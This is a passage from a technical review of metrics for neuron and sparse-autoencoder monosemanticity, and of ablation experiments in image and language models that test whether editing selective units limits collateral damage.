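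Averages can hide a lot, so Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare whole distributions of activations. For each of $k$ labelled concepts, they estimate the distribution $p_i$ of a unit's activations on inputs with that concept. With $M$ as the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ as entropy in bits, their separability score, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, is

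$$S = \sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. On texts from 14 categories, the neurons of the language model Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.41, compared with 0.62 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.68 for one with about 65,000.

But a unit can separate concepts without being dedicated to any of them. A unit whose activation is always near 1 on world news, 2 on sport, 3 on business and 4 on science would get a perfect score because its distributions for the four topics never overlap, yet ablating it would remove information about all of them. Fereidouni and colleagues also assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. A latent that fires on only one text in the dataset therefore gets the maximum score whatever it represents, which favours sparse dictionaries.

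Härle and colleagues proposed the Feature Monosemanticity Score in 2025. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, describe it as the change in a concept classifier's performance when features are removed or added. If one feature alone carries the concept, removing it should make the classifier fail. But if two features each carried the whole concept, removing either would change little, so both would score low even if each responded only to that concept.

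Every label-based score can detect mixing only among the concepts on its list. A neuron that responds to sport and to Korean text will appear to respond only to sport when it is scored on a dataset of English news.

### Scores that compare a unit's inputs

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do without labels by measuring how alike a unit's images are. A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The MonoSemanticity Score is an average of these similarities, weighted by the unit's activations $a_n$ and $a_m$ after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1:

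$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, any unit that is rarely active would score near zero, but the reported scores reach 1.00, so Pach and colleagues probably computed the weighted average that their text describes.

They checked the score against human judgement. In each of 1,000 questions, people saw the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit next to the 16 for another, and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority choice agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 56 percent when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94 percent when they differed by more than 0.8. However, participants saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, and a unit's strongest activations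 are usually the ones most consistently tied to a single feature, as they were for the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied.

The rescaling also puts ordinary neurons at a disadvantage. If a neuron's activations run from −3 to 3, an image that leaves it at zero gets a weight of 0.5, while an image that leaves an SAE latent at zero gets no weight. The neuron's score is therefore close to the average similarity of all images in the dataset, almost regardless of what the images that activate it most strongly show. Pach and colleagues tested five layers of CLIP, a network that relates images to text. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01, and the best latent in SAEs of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86. Some of that gap must come from differences in how often the units are active.

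The score also depends on the encoder. An encoder is anisotropic if its vectors crowd together in one part of the space, so that even unrelated images seem similar. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average cosine between images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.33 in BLIP2, which both handle images and text, and 0.07 in DINOv3, which handles only images. A unit that fired on images at random would score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. When Filus and Pokuciński scored SAEs with each encoder, CLIP consistently gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

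Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs neither labels nor an encoder. It describes each image $n$ by the set $B_n$ of SAE latents that are above their own average activation, then compares two images by the latents they share:

$$T(n,m)=\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}$$

A latent's score is the average of $T$ over pairs of images that activate it. If two images each have ten latents in their sets and share four, $T$ is 4/16, or 0.25. The reasoning is that a latent for bird wings will tend to fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers, whereas a latent with several meanings will fire alongside a more varied set. This works less well for a concept that appears in many unrelated images. A latent for the colour red would fire on strawberries, fire engines and sunsets, which have little else in common, so it would get a low score despite having one meaning. Conversely,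 a latent that mixes two things that always appear together will score as if it had one meaning.

Filus and Pokuciński computed the rank correlation between the Tversky score and the embedding-based score across the latents of each of 54 SAEs. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.93. The table gives the figures for one type of SAE, which is four times as wide as the layer it is trained on and is trained with a fixed average number of active latents per image.

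| Network (also used as encoder) | 10 active latents | 32 active latents | 64 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| CLIP | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

They attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to anisotropy. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement is as strong for CLIP as for DINOv3 when 64 latents are active, and inflating every latent's score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. Small sets may be part of the problem, because with about ten active latents per image, one more or one fewer shared latent changes $T$ considerably.

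The two scores would lead an experimenter to pick quite different latents as the most monosemantic in the 10-latent CLIP dictionary. The scores can also disagree about individual latents in dictionaries where they agree well overall. In a DINOv3 dictionary, one latent's top images were a jumble of animals, textures, boats and food, while another's mixed islands with musical instruments. The Tversky score was 0.05 for the first and 0.12 for the second. The embedding-based score was roughly 0.3 for both and ranked them in the opposite order.

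### Descriptions and counts

Automated interpretability scores use language models in place of human raters. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* describes a version in which one model reads the texts that most strongly activate a latent and writes a short summary of what they share. Another model uses the summary to predict whether further texts will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. For SAEs trained on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average score was between 72 and 80 percent, depending on the layer.

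The score measures how well a short description predicts a unit's activations. The description "cat faces or the fronts of cars" could predict a unit perfectly, so that unit would score well despite having two meanings. A unit with one subtle meaning will score badly if the model writing the description misses it. The description is also based on the unit's strongest activations, so it can leave out what the unit responds to when it activates more weakly.

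One can measure monosemanticity without describing what a unit responds to by grouping the inputs that activate it into clusters and counting the clusters. The count depends on how different two inputs must be to belong to separate clusters. If a small difference is enough, Siamese and tabby cats count as two features.

Synthetic data removes this difficulty because the experimenter knows the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* reports such a test with 20-dimensional vectors and an SAE with 200 latents. The average number of true features that activated each latent fell as the features became sparser.

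Fereidouni and colleagues made a different count on real text, taking the 80 most active units for each concept and calculating the share common to all the concepts. For four parts of speech, this share was about 38 percent among Gemma's neurons and 18 percent among the latents of the smaller SAE. Many of the shared units still responded differently to different concepts, so the team developed the separability score.

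### Word forms and word meanings

A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers looks polysemantic, and researchers would often put this down to superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that it may simply be responding to the word. To separate the two explanations, they compared pairs of sentences that varied the word and the meaning independently:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
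|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

One study used 407 words from a corpus with hand-marked senses and measured how similar each network's neuron activations were at those words. In all nine networks, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

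They summarise this as a ratio, dividing the difference between those two conditions by the difference between the most similar condition (same word and meaning) and the least similar (neither). In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers. They argue that the effect isn't merely inherited from the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any processing. But the embeddings had ratios of 0.71 to 0.88. These figures fit at least as well with a signal that is already in the embeddings and fades as the network computes the word's meaning.

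SAEs don't remove the effect. Between 18 and 36 percent of the SAE features active on these ambiguous words were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer. In GPT-2, a dictionary of 128,000 features did no better than one of 32,000.

The most striking case is feature 5132 of the smaller GPT-2 dictionary, which was automatically labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fired on 47.5 percent of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, which seems doubtful for a feature that responds to so many different forms. A low Sense Selectivity Index shows only that a unit fails to separate two senses, and a unit that responds to nearly everything will also score low. The 18 to 36 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of features that track a particular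 word.

Their evidence for neurons is stronger. Without using sense labels, they looked for "form detectors", neurons that fire consistently on one word and much less on others. Of these, 67 percent were sense-blind and 0.1 percent were sense-selective. After they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for form detectors, 6.5 percent of the neurons it had flagged in GPT-2's layer 6 were no longer flagged, and the average across layers was about 10 percent. The correction is modest, but they describe it as a conservative lower bound.

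A unit that fires on "bank" in every sense, and on nothing else, is perfectly monosemantic if concepts are words, because "the word bank" would predict its activity without error. If concepts are meanings, the unit mixes finance with geography and its Sense Selectivity Index is 0. Nothing in the network determines which definition of a concept to use. Ait Hou and Hwa call such units monosemantic for a word form, and object only to counting them as evidence of superposition. Minegishi and colleagues, in a 2025 evaluation of SAEs built on ambiguous words, treat separating the senses as a sign of a good dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, by that standard, the original ReLU design performed competitively with newer ones.

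How finely a monosemanticity score should divide concepts depends on the edit. A unit that responds to the word "bank" in both senses is close to ideal for stopping a model from using the word, but suppressing talk of lenders with it would also damage talk of rivers. A monosemanticity score can predict side effects only if its concepts separate what the editor wants to change from what the editor wants to keep.

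### Splitting and absorption

SAEs with larger dictionaries also split features more finely, and there is no fact about whether one "San Francisco" feature or eleven is the right number. This splitting affects different scores in different ways. Fereidouni and colleagues found higher average separability in their larger dictionary on all five of their datasets. Pach and colleagues found that the best latent's score generally rose with width, up to 1.00 at 64 times the layer's size. Across all latents, however, scores improved only up to four times the layer's size, and in very wide dictionaries they fell below those of an SAE no wider than the layer. The two studies used different networks and data, so the scores may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

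Chanin and colleagues described a related problem, absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose one latent should fire on every word that begins with S, and another on the word "short". If their directions are perpendicular, a single latent halfway between them has a lower sparsity penalty than the two together, as in the earlier example with A, B and C. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that has absorbed the first-letter feature, while the S latent does not fire on "short".

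One latent fires only on words that begin with S and the other only on "short", so both look monosemantic when judged by their inputs. But ablating the S latent leaves information about the first letter of "short" intact, while ablating the "short" latent removes that information along with information about the word itself.

A score that examines directions would notice. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, define the polysemanticity of a dictionary with $m$ latents as

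$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{v}_\ell)\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a latent's direction and the $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ are the directions of the true concepts. The "short" latent is at 45 degrees to each of its two concepts, so it contributes 0.5 to the sum, while a pure latent contributes nothing. Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so this score works only on synthetic data. Even a perfect result wouldn't guarantee clean steering, since the five overlapping directions in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues give $P=0$.

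### When an SAE can recover single features

Much of this measurement is necessary because SAEs don't reliably find the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, in an idealised setting, SAEs find the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. The SAE in the proof computes a dot product for each feature and replaces negative results with zero.

Suppose three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, so that the dot product between any two directions is −0.5. If their true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first feature's reading is 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3. The second feature's reading is zero and the third's is negative, so both features are lost. If only one feature were present, its reading would be exact. Recovery is complete in the limit where features practically never occur together. The proof assumes that features are independent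 and that their directions never overlap positively, and neither assumption is likely to hold in a language model.

Mencattini and colleagues reach a compatible result from the opposite assumption about geometry. They assume that all concepts are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, but that the SAE can use only a few latents at a time. If every latent is pure, the average number of active latents (the rate) plus the reconstruction error (the distortion) equals the average number of concepts present. For example, if inputs contain five concepts on average and three latents are active, the error is 2. A latent that stands for two concepts at once can remove two units of error while adding only one to the rate.

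Whether combining concepts in one latent lowers an SAE's error depends on how often they occur together. Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents. The SAE could give B and C a latent each and ignore A, or it could replace B's latent with a joint one for A and B. The joint latent gives the lower error whenever B occurs with A more often than without it. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that the training data cause polysemanticity in SAEs, and that a better architecture or optimiser can't remove it without making rate or distortion worse. They acknowledge that real SAEs are messier than this model. If the result carries over, it is a problem for editing, because the concepts that editors most need to separate, such as dangerous and ordinary chemistry, often appear together.

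They also used the theory to audit existing scores. In the theory, loosening the limits on rate and distortion can never increase the lowest achievable polysemanticity. They therefore took pairs of SAEs in which one had both a lower rate and a lower distortion than the other (or a tie on one of them), and counted how often each score rated that SAE as the less polysemantic, the reverse of what they expected. They examined nine scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. These are the best and worst results for one type of SAE on Gemma:

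| SAEBench score | Pairs in the wrong order | Rank correlation with the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 35% | 0.19 |
| Splitting | 44% | 0.21 |
| Unlearning | 76% | −0.54 |
| Automated interpretability | 89% | −0.68 |

A random score would get 50 percent of the pairs wrong. Mencattini and colleagues infer that automated interpretability is an unreliable measure of polysemanticity. By contrast, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* treats it as more accurate than a simple variance measure and uses it to show that a reweighted SAE is more monosemantic, by 3.8 percentage points on average.

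The audit judges the scores more harshly than the theory justifies. The theorem concerns the best possible SAE within each limit, while the audit compares trained SAEs that may be far from the best. A well-trained SAE could beat a badly trained one on rate, distortion and purity all at once, and the audit would count a score as wrong for correctly reflecting this. The results do show that the scores disagree with one another. Sparse probing and splitting agreed weakly with the expected order, while unlearning and automated interpretability disagreed with it more strongly.

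### Inputs and effects

Almost all of these scores depend on which inputs activate a unit and how strongly. SAEBench includes tests that intervene on features, but its scores are for whole dictionaries, so they can't be used to rank the units within one. The Feature Monosemanticity Score involves removing features, but it measures the effect on a classifier. Some studies checked their scores against interventions afterwards. Ait Hou and Hwa found that ablating sense-selective neurons affected one meaning more specifically than ablating sense-blind ones, and Filus and Pokuciński found that removing a class's main latents generally did more damage to that class in SAEs with higher average scores. In both cases, the score itself doesn't measure what the unit does to the network's output.

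In *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, an informal, undated project write-up, Huang tried to build that information into the measurement. Huang used the ten neurons in GPT-2 small that best tracked prepositions and replaced each neuron's activation on a word with its activation on a word from another text, matching prepositions with prepositions and non-prepositions with non-prepositions. If the neuron encodes only whether the word is a preposition, the model's output should stay the same.

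For all ten neurons, these swaps disturbed the output distribution less than random ones did. The difference was greatest for the three neurons that tracked prepositions best, but Huang judged the results too noisy to establish a correlation. Measuring the effect on the model's loss instead gave erratic results, and for two neurons even the random swap lowered the loss.

A larger study suggests that the inputs a feature responds to are a poor guide to its effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated SAE features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores for every possible next token changed. They rarely found a feature whose effects all pointed in one direction. Features tied to facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features involved in operations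 such as copying an earlier word mostly had scattered effects. This is to be expected, because a copying feature can fire in a consistent set of situations while the word to be copied changes with the prompt.

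## Removing selective and unselective neurons

The simplest way to test whether editing monosemantic neurons causes less collateral damage is to remove neurons and record what the network can no longer do. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, where every test image has a class label, so they could measure the damage to each class. Later studies removed neurons from language models, where intended effects are harder to separate from side effects.

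### Total damage in image classifiers

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts the damage from removing it. The paper used a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The last two are convolutional networks, in which each unit detects a pattern at every position in the image, and ablating a unit removes its output at all of those positions.

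They computed each unit's class selectivity index, then set the unit to zero and measured how much the loss on test images changed.

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network, where removing many of the highly selective units had little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The results were similar for mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

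The negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Depth may also have made the overall correlation more negative, because selectivity rises with depth and ablations in early layers do more damage. Pooling the layers would therefore tend to give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer.

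The damage also depends on the value at which removed units are fixed. When Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units from CIFAR-10 networks, fixing them at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. One would expect the opposite for neurons that are seldom silent, but these networks use ReLU, so zero is a common activation. A unit that is usually silent and occasionally very active almost never takes its average value, which probably makes the average a less natural replacement than zero.

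Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network's performance, and that explaining networks through such units could mislead researchers. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general.

They measured total loss, which is the main limitation for the question of side effects. Removing a unit that only helps the network recognise cats could raise the loss as much as removing one that helps a little with every class, but only the first removal would be a clean edit for someone who wanted the network to forget cats.

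### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment and recorded accuracy for each class separately. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it reduced accuracy across all scenes only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points, and accuracy also fell for fountains and hot springs.

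These figures are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. With $K$ classes and a drop of $\Delta_k$ in class $k$,

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, or 0.1 points when averaged over all 365 classes, which is about half of the overall drop of 0.2 points. In the three AlexNet layers for which every unit was plotted, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. In the last of these layers, however, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed individually.

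Total damage and the concentration of damage can vary independently. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and a researcher removes one of three units:

| Unit removed | Drop in the worst-hit class | Drop in each of the other nine | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

P and Q do the same total damage, but P harms one class and Q harms all ten. The damage from R is as concentrated as the damage from P, but only a quarter as large. If P and R are selective and Q is not, selectivity predicts little about the overall drop but a great deal about how the drop is distributed.

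In AlexNet trained on Places, removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy less, as in the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, but lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Since the overall drop is the average of the class drops, the remaining classes must have tended to lose less when the unit was more selective. If the worst-hit class is the target, removing more selective units therefore had larger target effects and smaller side effects. This is the clearest support from image classifiers for the claim that editing monosemantic neurons causes less collateral damage than editing polysemantic ones in the same network.

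But this comparison picks the target after the fact, as whichever class the removal hurt most, whereas an editor has to choose it in advance. Zhou and colleagues tested how well selectivity predicts that class. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies of AlexNet, using each unit's selectivity for every class, and then had it predict the worst-hit class for units in two other copies. It was right 38 percent of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but an editor who relied on it would usually pick the wrong class. Some of the errors may be near misses, such as predicting "bedroom" for a unit whose removal hurts accuracy on youth hostels slightly more.

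The largest of 365 class drops will also be above zero by chance, even if a unit has no special connection with any class. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, by randomly rotating the layer's activation space, zeroing one coordinate and rotating back. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a unit, so chance does not explain the concentration of damage. It also did slightly less damage overall.

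A unit's strength, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its weights, is harder to rule out because it predicted both the overall damage from removing the unit and the damage to the worst-hit class. A matched comparison would pair a selective unit with an unselective one that has the same effect on the target class, then compare the losses in the other 364 classes. Zhou and colleagues measured the class drops needed for this comparison, but they report correlations across all units instead.

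Removing a single unit rarely makes a network lose a class completely. Removing five units one after another, each time choosing the unit that hurt a given class most, lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average. Removing ten this way lowered it by more than 40 points. Removing equal numbers of units at random made a negligible difference. An editor who wants the network to lose a class therefore usually has to remove a group of units, and the side effects of removing the whole group matter.

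### Shared parts of a scene

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of removing groups like these. They used VGG-16, another convolutional network trained on Places, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell that class from all the others. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

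| Units removed | Ski resorts against everything else (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and reduced overall accuracy by 0.7 points. The result was similar for the other classes, with accuracy on the chosen class falling to 53.0 percent on average.

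This is a clean edit by most standards, but it has side effects. Even if accuracy on ski resorts had fallen from 100 percent to zero, the average over 365 classes would have dropped by only 0.27 points, so at least 0.4 of the 0.7 points must come from other classes. The average doesn't show which ones, and the loss could be heavy for a few snowy scenes and close to zero for kitchens.

Bau and colleagues chose these units for their effect, not their selectivity, so the experiment shows that clean edits are possible but not that monosemanticity makes them clean. Their separate measure of interpretability is more awkward for that explanation. They scored each unit by how closely the parts of an image where it was most active coincided with the parts that showed a given concept, such as snow. The units that matched a concept best were important to many classes, while units that were important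 to one class or none matched less well.

This makes sense, because a good snow detector helps the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos alike. But it means that when the target is a class, more monosemantic units cause more side effects. A unit that responds only to snow is highly monosemantic for the concept of snow, yet removing it to make the network forget ski resorts will also damage recognition of other snowy scenes. The same unit would score fairly low on the class selectivity index. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which a unit's match with a visual concept predicted damage to its worst-hit class less well than its class selectivity did.

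*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, some only to specific classes, and some to none. Removing a unit from the last group is harmless whether or not it is monosemantic, so including such units in a comparison can make either kind appear to cause little collateral damage.

Bau and colleagues also edited a network that generates pictures of churches, choosing units by the concept they matched. Removing 20 tree units eliminated more than half of the tree pixels. In their example images, other objects stayed in place, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that trees had hidden. The units were chosen for matching the same concept the edit targeted, so the mismatch between snow and ski resorts does not arise. Bau and colleagues did not compare these units with equally strong units that matched trees less well.

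The effect of turning units up depended on the context. Activating 20 door units could add a door to a building, for instance in place of a window, but produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. The later layers evidently suppressed the signal where a door would make no sense. This filtering limits the side effects of an edit, and would do so for a polysemantic unit as well.

### Neurons for a language or a skill

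Language models have no class labels, so researchers need another way to find selective neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect a property of the text from the activations of only a few neurons. Training a classifier limited to one neuron identifies the neuron that best tracks the property. They applied this method to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found neurons that were active almost only in French text, in code written in Go, or in US patent documents.

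They then set one such neuron to zero on every token and measured the loss on different kinds of text. Removing the French neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8 percent on average in the smallest model and by 0.2 percent in the largest. The loss on other text barely changed.

The small effect on other text mostly results from how the neuron was chosen. If a neuron's activation is close to zero outside French, setting it to zero changes almost nothing there, whatever later layers do with its output. The experiment confirms that the neuron is nearly inactive on other text and that the model uses it for French. It doesn't show whether amplifying the neuron would affect other text as little, and it has no comparison group of polysemantic neurons.

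The edit also had much less effect in larger models. The largest model has about 44 times as many neurons as the smallest (about 524,000 versus 12,000), and removing one neuron had about one-fortieth of the effect. Presumably the larger model spreads its knowledge of French over many more neurons. Suppressing French in it would require removing a group of neurons, and their combined side effects can't be predicted from the single-neuron figure.

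Gurnee and colleagues were careful about calling these neurons monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the neurons for programming languages don't fire inside code comments. A neuron might respond to some other feature so rarely that a random sample would miss it. Side effects on rare features are also easy to miss, because damage to a rare feature will hardly change the average loss on English text.

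They also found a neuron whose strongest activations are misleading. It fires on a wide variety of unrelated phrases, but 16 of its 20 strongest activations across 10 billion tokens came from German words that begin with "Schönhe". Judged by those examples alone, the neuron would look monosemantic, and a researcher might expect removing it to affect very little else.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on groups of neurons in six language models, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers ablated the 0.1 percent of neurons most closely tied to it. Ablating the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 percent and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. The models then made grammatical errors but could still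 mostly reason. Ablating physical reasoning neurons led the models to write well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

This is the strongest separation between domains in these studies, and it holds for groups large enough to have a sizeable effect. The 20.4 percent is part of the intended effect if the aim was to damage language ability in general, but it is large collateral damage if the aim was to remove a single language task.

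Removing selective neurons can also affect an ability that seems separate from the one they support. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. In a model trained for harmlessness, removing the neurons associated with harmlessness lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In a model trained for helpfulness, removing helpfulness neurons lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness by about 5.

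The second edit had a side effect of about 0.7 points for each point of target effect. This could happen even if each neuron carries only one feature, because the two objectives often conflict. A reward model that gives higher scores to refusals of doubtful requests will also give lower scores to helpful answers to innocent ones, so weakening one preference strengthens the other.

### Two senses of one word

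Ait Hou and Hwa made the most direct comparison of selective and unselective neurons in a language model. They defined selectivity narrowly, calling a neuron sense-selective if it separates two senses of a word and sense-blind if it does not.

For 53 ambiguous words, they ablated four groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2: neurons selective for sense A, neurons selective for sense B, sense-blind neurons, and random neurons. Each group was spread over all the layers, and every group had the same number of neurons in a given layer. They set each neuron to its average value at the position of the ambiguous word, then measured the change in perplexity on sentences with each sense. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a higher value means worse predictions.

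They define specificity as the absolute difference between the changes for the two senses. The last column below gives an additional calculation, the smaller change divided by the larger, ignoring signs. This treats the more affected sense as the target.

| Neurons ablated | Change for sense A | Change for sense B | Specificity | Smaller change ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
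| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 | 0.04 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. That figure matches the average specificity for sense A (0.66) and sense B (2.52), divided by the specificity for sense-blind neurons (0.24). The ratio is 2.8 for sense A alone and 10.5 for sense B.

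Specificity is the difference between the changes in perplexity for the two senses, so edits with larger effects tend to score higher. Doubling both changes would double an edit's specificity, even though the proportion of collateral damage would stay the same. The sense-blind group scores low partly because ablating it changed perplexity by at most 0.17 points for either sense. Dividing one change by the other removes this dependence on size. The selective groups still do better on this ratio, though the sense-A group's advantage over the sense-blind group shrinks slightly, from a factor of 2.8 to about 2.3.

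If a stronger edit to the sense-blind group increased both of its effects in proportion, changing the more affected sense by 0.55 would change the other by about 0.23, compared with 0.10 for the sense-A group. But the sense-blind effects are so small that their ratio could easily be due to chance.

Ablating the random group lowered perplexity by 0.64 points for sense A, a bigger change than the 0.55 from ablating the neurons selective for that sense. Removing neurons chosen at random can therefore change perplexity by half a point or more, and only the change of 2.62 for sense B is much larger than that. Ait Hou and Hwa acknowledge that the effects are small. Their main evidence is the earlier comparison of activations, in which sharing a word made activations more alike than sharing a meaning did.

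Some of the specificity also follows from how the neurons were sorted. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average makes a bigger change where the activation is far from average. If a neuron is unusually active for lenders and close to its average for riversides, the replacement mostly changes its activation in sentences about lenders. A sense-blind neuron has similar activations for both senses, so the replacement changes them by similar amounts. The output could still have failed to follow this pattern, because activations don't reliably predict effects, but the edits to the selective groups were already more specific before the model computed anything further.

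Other measurements support the distinction between sense-selective and sense-blind neurons. The unedited model favoured the right sense 73 percent of the time, judged by the probability it gave to words such as "loan" or "river". Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, and ablating sense-blind neurons by less than 1. Ait Hou and Hwa also ablated neurons for ten individual words in a single layer. The selective neurons were between 5 and 72 times as specific as the sense-blind ones, but these ratios have very small denominators, such as the sense-blind group's specificity of 0.010 for "match".

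Ablating selective neurons disturbed the model more in total than ablating sense-blind or random groups. In GPT-2 and other models of up to 345 million parameters, it changed the distribution over next tokens three to five times as much. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the change was 1.2 to 2.1 times as large. An editor who chose units only by the smallest overall disturbance would pick the sense-blind neurons, which barely affect either sense.

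Removing sense-blind neurons is a poor way to edit a word in all its senses, even if each neuron responds to only one word, because many other neurons also carry the word's identity. In GPT-2, a classifier could identify the word about 85 percent of the time from the activations of any of the groups, including the random one. Removing 142 neurons therefore leaves most of that information in place.

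### Keeping a weight edit to selective neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether the same distinction improves ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a practical editing method that alters the weights of one layer to change a stored fact or association. They used ROME to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word and measured the damage to the other sense. The filtered version restricted the edit to sense-selective neurons, and the blind-only version restricted it to sense-blind neurons.

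| Version of ROME | Selectivity of the edit |
|---|---|
| Filtered to sense-selective neurons | 0.540 |
| Standard, all neurons | 0.519 |
| Sense-blind neurons only | 0.512 |

The filtered edits were more selective than the standard ones, and the advantage was consistent enough across the tests that chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002). But the gain was only 0.021, or 4 percent of the standard score, and the biggest gain in any layer was 0.046.

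The blind-only version scored only 0.007 below the standard one. If sense-blind neurons were a major source of collateral damage, an edit confined to them should have scored much lower. Most of the damage to the other sense must have some other cause, such as the way ROME computes the weight change or the later layers that both senses share. Limiting ROME to fewer neurons might also weaken the edit, and weaker edits tend to do less damage. The selectivity scores alone don't show whether the three versions changed the intended prediction equally well.

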